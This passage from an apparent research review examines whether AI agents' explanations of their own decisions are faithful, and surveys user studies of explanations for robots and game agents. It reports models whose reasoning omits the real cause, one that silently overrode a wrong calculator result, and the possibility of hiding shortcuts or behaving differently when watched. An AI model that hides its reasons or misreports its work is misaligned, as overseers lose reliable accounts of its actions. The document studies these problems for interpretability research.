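About nine-tenths of this benefit came from having a sensible explanation of the answer, regardless of which model wrote it. Substituting an explanation by a different model that had given the same answer lowered the score by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The remaining benefit is evidence that a model has information about its own decisions that other models lack, although CHIVE's test of small trained models found no such advantage.

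Some explanations misled the predictors. In 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors answered wrongly after reading the explanation. In one such case, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The researchers recorded only one answer to each version, so chance may have played a part, but Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

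These results are compatible with the failures in the other studies because the tasks differ. A model may correctly report that a low battery favours charging without knowing that the threshold is 30. That is enough to predict many similar cases, but not to identify the smallest change that would alter the decision. The inputs here were also short lists of relevant facts, whereas CHIVE looks for behaviour with a surprising cause, such as the name of a variable.

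### Written reasoning as a record of causes

Reasoning written before a decision has an advantage over an explanation written afterwards because it can be part of the cause. Mayne, Kang and colleagues found that such reasoning also helped predictors. It can still give the wrong cause or omit the real one.

Karvonen and colleagues ran CHIVE on the small Qwen model with its written reasoning turned on. One prompt asked the model to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning gave the show's popularity as the reason. But the show was first on the list, and when CHIVE moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

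In another case, a user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was "the world's first fascist dictator". The model portrayed the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses, and in 27 of them its reasoning did not discuss how to portray him. When an invented name replaced Wilson's, the model portrayed the peace-seeking leader in only 3 of 30 responses. The model's knowledge of the real Wilson had overridden the instruction, and its reasoning did not show this.

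This can also happen when an agent uses tools. Karvonen and colleagues describe a case where a calculator returned a wrong result and the model reported the right one without mentioning the discrepancy. An interpretability tool suggested that the model had already worked out the answer while reading the problem. A log of that run would show a calculator call followed by an answer, and a reader could easily assume that the answer came from the calculator. These are selected examples, so they show that models do consequential work without writing it down, but not how often.

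Training could also encourage such gaps. If training penalized a model for discussing shortcuts in its reasoning, the model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts, or by still taking them but not mentioning them. Someone who read only the reasoning could not tell which had happened.

In a paired account, a reason missing from the text may still have influenced the decision. How strongly its absence suggests that it had no influence depends partly on whether training ever encouraged the model to leave it out.

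Training can make models' written reasoning more faithful, but the gains may be narrow. Hase and Potts (2026) tried this in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Hase and Potts's method gained 35 percentage points when researchers had planted a hint in the prompt, but only 2 on more general questions.

### When to rely on them

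Self-explanations are most useful for suggesting what to test. Each takes one extra model call, while a full CHIVE investigation costs one or two dollars. Writing a counterfactual may also help a model find the important parts of its input. In *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to name the most important word in each of 100 film reviews. Replacing that word changed the model's classification of 62 reviews, or 69 if the model had written a counterfactual first. On shorter product reviews, writing a counterfactual first made no difference.

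Models other than the agent can also suggest causes for its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues described four odd behaviours to older Claude models, without revealing the causes that an interpretability tool had found. For each behaviour, the models named the right cause within three guesses at least 60% of the time. Plausible causes are often easy to find, but it is harder to tell which one is right.

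A valid counterfactual that changes more than necessary is also a good start, because a program can shrink it. If the robot charges at 25 and the agent correctly explains that it would continue at 40, the program can try 32, 28, 30 and 29 to find the threshold of 30. This assumes the range has only one threshold, and an agent that behaves randomly needs several runs at each level. Models are much better at producing valid counterfactuals than minimal ones, so it makes sense to ask them for any change that would work and then shrink it by replay.

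Readers can rely on a cause the agent gives for its decision if, in repeated fresh runs, altering that cause changes the decision much more often than rerunning the original does. Without that test, a self-explanation deserves some trust when the decision depends on a few clearly stated facts and the reader wants only a rough idea of how the agent would treat similar cases. It deserves much less when the behaviour is strange, when the exact threshold matters, or when the agent might benefit from hiding its reasons. Mayne, Kang and colleagues studied only models with no clear incentive to mislead, and they leave open whether their results extend to models that have one.

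Some explanations cannot be tested by editing the prompt. Suppose an agent says that it behaved well for reasons unrelated to being watched. Testing this would require an edit that removes the agent's suspicion of being watched and leaves everything else the same, and there may be no such edit.

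## Whether the explanations help people

Most tests of self-explanations used other language models to predict the agent's behaviour from the explanations. People may find the same explanations more or less useful than the models did, and only experiments with people can show which.

### What one can measure

An explanation can help in several ways, and each needs its own test. With the delivery robot, the tests might look like this:

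| Outcome | Possible test |
|---|---|
| predicting decisions | describe a new situation, such as a battery at 28 and a clear corridor, and ask what the robot will do |
| finding a fault | give the robot a faulty gauge and ask people why it ran out of power |
| satisfaction | ask people how clear and complete the explanation is |
| trust | ask people how far they would rely on the robot |
| trust that matches reliability | give some people a reliable robot and others an unreliable one, and see whether the first group relies on it more |

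The first two tests have right answers, but satisfaction and trust are opinions. People can like an explanation that teaches them very little. "The robot charged to make sure your parcel arrives" is pleasant and easy to follow, but a reader could not use it to work out whether the robot would charge with its battery at 35. "The robot charged because its battery was below 30" is duller but answers that question. Asking people whether they understand the robot has the same problem, because readers of the first explanation may feel that they do.

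An explanation that increases trust does harm if it makes people rely more on a robot that often fails. None of the trust results below comes from comparing a reliable agent with an unreliable one, so they can't show whether explanations help people trust the right agents.

Some recent studies measure these outcomes separately. In *HiBRIDGE* (2026), participants watched clips of a robot talking with two people, then rated its explanations in one task and had to infer its behaviour in others. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly assigned 70 people to receive explanations or not, and set separate hypotheses for satisfaction, trust, mental effort and finding the cause of an agent's failure. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) had people predict an agent's next move before and after they read an explanation. This shows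 how much each person improved, but some of the improvement may come from having a second try.

Other studies measure only preference. For each of six smart-home scenes, Trapp and colleagues offered 17 of their personal contacts a causal explanation, a counterfactual one or none, and reminded them beforehand that every explanation was correct. Such a study can show which kind of explanation people prefer, but not whether they would notice a false one, such as the explanation of Alice's lamp.

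### A robot in a university hall

The most direct test of adding a counterfactual is a 2024 experiment that Love, Andriella and Alenyà describe in *What Would I Do If...?* They left a robot in the entrance hall of a university building for eight hours a day over four days, where it tried to start conversations with passers-by. The robot gave each person it detected a score:

score = confidence in detecting the person's pose × engagement

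Each person's engagement score depended on their distance from the robot and on whether the two were looking at each other. The robot waved at the person with the highest score if that score was above a threshold, and otherwise greeted nobody in particular.

When someone came up to the robot, its tablet showed a photograph of the moment of its last decision, with the people in it labelled by letter. The text below the photograph depended on the participant's randomly assigned group. A program generated the explanations by searching a causal model for a variable with a threshold at which the decision would change. If it found several such variables, it picked one at random.

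The participant then imagined another person, Bob, standing two metres from the robot, and predicted what the robot would do if one fact about Bob were different. The question used the same variable as the explanation. The participant could choose one of three decisions or "I don't know". A correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −1, so guessing among the three decisions would score −0.33 on average.

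Of the 115 people who took the test, the researchers excluded 23 who had interacted with the robot before. The other 92 scored as follows:

| Group | People | Example of what they read | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| decision only | 30 | the robot tried to get Person A to talk to it | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| reason | 31 | the same, because Person A was looking at it | 0.23 | 0.89 |
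| reason plus counterfactual | 31 | the same, and if Person A had not been looking, it would have tried Person B | 0.03 | 0.91 |

Love and colleagues report that people who read only a reason made significantly better predictions than people who read only the decision. Adding a counterfactual to the reason made predictions significantly worse, and no better than those of the group with no explanation.

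These results are weaker than they appear because the published statistics are inconsistent. The scores of the two groups with explanations differ by 0.20, and the standard deviations imply a standard error of about 0.23 for that difference. A simple comparison of the groups would therefore give an F statistic of about 0.8, far from significant, but the paper reports 6.62 for a regression with the type of explanation as its only predictor. Unless the analysis used an adjustment the paper doesn't describe, the experiment is only weak evidence that the counterfactual did harm. It does give some reason to doubt that adding a counterfactual brings a large benefit.

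The experiment also had low statistical power. The researchers estimated it at 0.69 for the comparison between the two kinds of explanation, so a study of this size would miss an effect as large as they assumed about three times in ten. Each person answered only one question, and scores seemed to depend on its subject. The mean score was 0.37 for questions about distance and slightly below zero for each of the other three variables. The experiment covered only a single decision by the robot, so it did not test how people follow a chain of decisions.

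Love and colleagues offer two possible reasons why a counterfactual might hurt. The extra sentence may have given people too much to take in while they stood in a hallway, or it may have given them a false idea of what the robot wanted. If the robot explains that it would have approached Person C had C been more engaged, people may conclude that it preferred C and settled for A. Love and colleagues measured neither mental effort nor beliefs about the robot's intentions, so they could not tell which reason was right. They also cite an earlier study by van der Waa and colleagues, in which contrastive rules did not significantly improve people's predictions of a system's advice.

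### Shorter explanations for agents with goals and plans

Winikoff used contrast to shorten explanations instead. In the coffee example, naming a foil cut the number of reasons from six to two. The agent's program forms a tree of goals, and the filter removes any goal above both the fact and the foil, because that goal would be a reason for either. The filter keeps the conditions that made the chosen branch possible, the alternatives that were unavailable, and the agent's preferences among the rest.

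Winikoff tested the filter on 1,000 randomly generated trees. The longer the full explanation was, the more the filter shortened it. Once full explanations had more than ten reasons, the median length of the contrastive ones stayed roughly constant as the full ones grew.

Winikoff then tested the explanations on people, using written scenarios about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. One group read full explanations, one read contrastive explanations and one read none. At the end, everyone saw both kinds of explanation for each scenario and chose between them. Of the 161 people who responded, Winikoff excluded 30 for failing attention checks and 27 for giving inconsistent answers about trust, which left 104 in the analysis.

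| What the agent did | Contrastive explanation | Which kind people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| took ingredients from the cupboard | all the ingredients were at home | contrastive |
| mixed the ingredients by hand | it had no mixer | contrastive |
| flipped a pancake with a spatula | it had a spatula | full |
| flew towards a charging station with a low battery | it was not at the charging station | full |
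| gave supplies to a first responder | it was there with the supplies, which it had not yet delivered | no clear preference |
| flew towards the depot | it was not at the depot and had no supplies | no clear preference |

People preferred full explanations in two scenarios, and Winikoff suggests this was likely because the filtered explanations used the wrong foil. In the pancake scenario, the foil was flipping the pancake by tossing it, so the filter removed the fact that the first side was ready. Someone who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake *now* would have found the answer useless.

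The drone scenario has the same problem. Its foil was to charge immediately, so the contrastive explanation leaves out the low battery. But the drone had just accepted a request to guide a responder, and many people would have wanted to know why it wasn't guiding them.

The contrastive group trusted both systems more than the group with full explanations did. Median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 versus 3.0 for the pancake robot and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone. Neither group trusted the systems significantly more than people who had read no explanation did. In two scenarios, people with full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people with none.

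Winikoff suspects that long or complex explanations reduce trust. Mistakes in the text may also have contributed to the drone's result. In the last two scenarios, the full explanations, but not the contrastive ones, mention guiding the responder, although the drone's task was to deliver supplies. But these mistakes can't explain the result for the pancake robot.

The study provides little evidence about understanding. Participants only rated their own understanding, and the contrastive group gave significantly higher ratings in just one of the six scenarios. With six separate tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one such result would be about one in four even if the explanations made no difference. The two groups also rated the quality and level of detail of their explanations similarly. Nobody had to predict what the robot or drone would do next, so the study neither confirms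 nor contradicts the result from the university hall.

### Ratings of explanations for a self-driving car

CEMA finds causes by simulating alternative futures, and its user study also relied on ratings. Gyevnar and colleagues first asked 54 people to explain a simulated car's behaviour in their own words. Another 200 people then rated a mix of explanations for each driving scenario, drawn from five that CEMA generated and the 25 best that people gave.

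The researchers highlighted CEMA's explanations in bold for about half the ratings. Without the highlighting, people rated CEMA's explanations 0.22 points higher than the human ones on a five-point scale, but there was no significant difference when CEMA's were highlighted. Matching the best explanations by ordinary people is an achievement for an automatic system, although these people were not driving experts and had no access to the car's planner.

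Half the participants answered questions about trust before reading the explanations and half afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher in the second group. Since everyone read explanations from both CEMA and people, this small difference can't be attributed to CEMA alone. People who gave CEMA's explanations higher ratings also trusted self-driving cars more, but they may have been more favourable to such cars from the start.

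Trust stayed low overall. Several participants said they would rather the car drove more cautiously, even if that was less efficient. Such people may fully understand an explanation of why the car merged early and still object to the decision.

### Earlier experiments with a strategy game

The best evidence that causal explanations improve prediction comes from an older paper, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020). It studied an agent that played StarCraft II, a game in which players build bases and armies and try to destroy their opponent's. The paper's action influence model is a structural causal model in which each causal link is associated with an action. If a user asks why the agent built supply depots instead of barracks, the program compares the chains of effects that follow from the two actions. Its answer is that having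 more supply depots serves the agent's goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

The researchers divided 120 people equally among four groups. Each person watched five clips, and those in the groups with explanations could ask why the agent had or had not taken an action. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. A correct prediction earned two points and "I don't know" earned one.

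| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| none | 8.53 |
| the variables relevant to the action | 8.97 |
| causal, with finer detail about actions | 10.20 |
| causal | 10.90 |

The simpler causal explanations led to significantly better predictions than no explanation or a list of relevant variables. The gain was moderate, since someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8.

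In the same study, people who read the causal explanations did better on the prediction test, but they did not rate their own understanding significantly higher than the other groups did, or trust the agent significantly more. Ratings of understanding are a poor substitute for a prediction test, because on their own they would have missed this benefit.

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extended this method to cover links between decisions. In a preliminary study, 30 people wrote 240 explanations of the StarCraft agent's behaviour, and they often mentioned a later action that the current one would make possible. The paper's "distal" explanations also include such an action. For instance, the agent trains marines because it has too few units, and training them will let it attack.

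A further 90 people predicted actions in three scenarios, each time with a different kind of explanation:

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| defeating an enemy | 38% correct | 50–53% | 60% |
| rescuing a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| building something together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Distal explanations did better than no explanation in every scenario, but they were significantly better than causal ones only in the collaborative task, where participants had to choose their own next action rather than the agent's. An explanation that states the agent's intended next action is especially useful for deciding how to help it, and may come close to giving participants the answer.

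### Trials that go beyond a single decision

Few trials since then have tested explanations of a sequence of decisions. The closest to finding a change point is a small study in *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025). The system lets users search recordings of an agent for clips that match a description, such as "starts in lane 1 and ends in lane 4".

The researchers built a simulated car that drove normally until a particular event, such as being in the second lane and above another car on the screen. A different policy then took over and tried to cause collisions. Thirteen graduate students had to find the trigger. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five watched clips that another program had selected as important.

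Amitai and colleagues report that the students with ASQ-IT performed better, and that they formed and tested hypotheses about the trigger. This fits the earlier point that important moments don't have to be change points. But 13 people are too few to determine how large the advantage is, and the system only shows clips, so users have to work out the cause themselves.

In a separate test, most of the 38 participants, who had no training in logic, could match clips to searches. About 90% answered correctly on four of the six questions. Almost all the mistakes came from confusing the positions of cars or misunderstanding conditions on what happened between the start and end of a clip. People might also make similar mistakes with accounts of whole runs.

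In the most recent study, *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) asked eight experienced strategy-game players to predict what would happen several steps ahead in a simple game. The players answered different questions with and without a graph of the causal links between the numbers of each kind of unit. All eight answers were correct with the graph, and four of eight were correct without it.

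The researchers call this exploratory. It is still encouraging because even those without the graph could look back through earlier states and see scores for how much each feature mattered. However, one player first mistook a pair of links in a graph for a contradiction, and understood them only after the experimenter stepped in. The graphs also summarize how the game tends to develop under the agent's policy rather than one recorded run.

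No published trial appears to have tested a paired account, which gives people the change points of a run with a cause and a minimal counterfactual for each. There is also little research to build on. Gajcin and colleagues cite a controlled study in which counterfactuals improved people's understanding of agents trained by reinforcement learning, but they note that researchers have mostly used such methods in simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

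### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "contrastive". In the university hall, the contrast added a sentence to the explanation, whereas Winikoff used it to shorten the explanation by removing reasons. Both results would make sense if people did worse with more text. In the StarCraft study, the more detailed causal explanations also scored slightly lower than the simpler ones, though that difference could easily be chance.

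Length alone can't explain how well an explanation works, because people did better with distal explanations, which add a later action to a causal explanation. The effect of an addition probably depends on whether it helps with the task. Someone building a structure with an agent needs to know what it will do next, but someone asked how a robot would react to Bob may gain nothing from hearing when it would have turned to Person B.

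Whether an explanation helps also depends on the choice of foil. The robot in the hall had no information about which alternative a passer-by had in mind, and Winikoff's program sometimes chose one that few people would have considered. Letting users name the foil, as Winikoff recommends, would avoid some of these failures. In the StarCraft study, people chose their own "why not" questions, which may be one reason the explanations helped.

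Finally, the tasks measured different things. Winikoff describes an earlier driving study by Omeiza and colleagues in which contrastive explanations did not significantly improve understanding but made people better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss. An explanation that does not improve prediction may therefore still help an accident investigator.

A better experiment could separate these factors by giving one group a reason, a second group the reason with a counterfactual, and a third group the reason with an irrelevant sentence as long as the counterfactual. The likely problem would be length if the second and third groups did equally badly, or the counterfactual if only the second did. Letting half of each group choose the foil would test whether choosing it matters, and asking everyone several questions would make the scores depend less on luck.

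For a whole run, a test should compare a list of separate pairs with a joined account. People would read one or the other for the delivery robot, then see a new run in which the robot takes a long detour at the second step and charges at the fifth. They would then say what would have happened without the detour. The run must be new because the joined account already gives the answer for the old one, so asking about the old run would only test memory.
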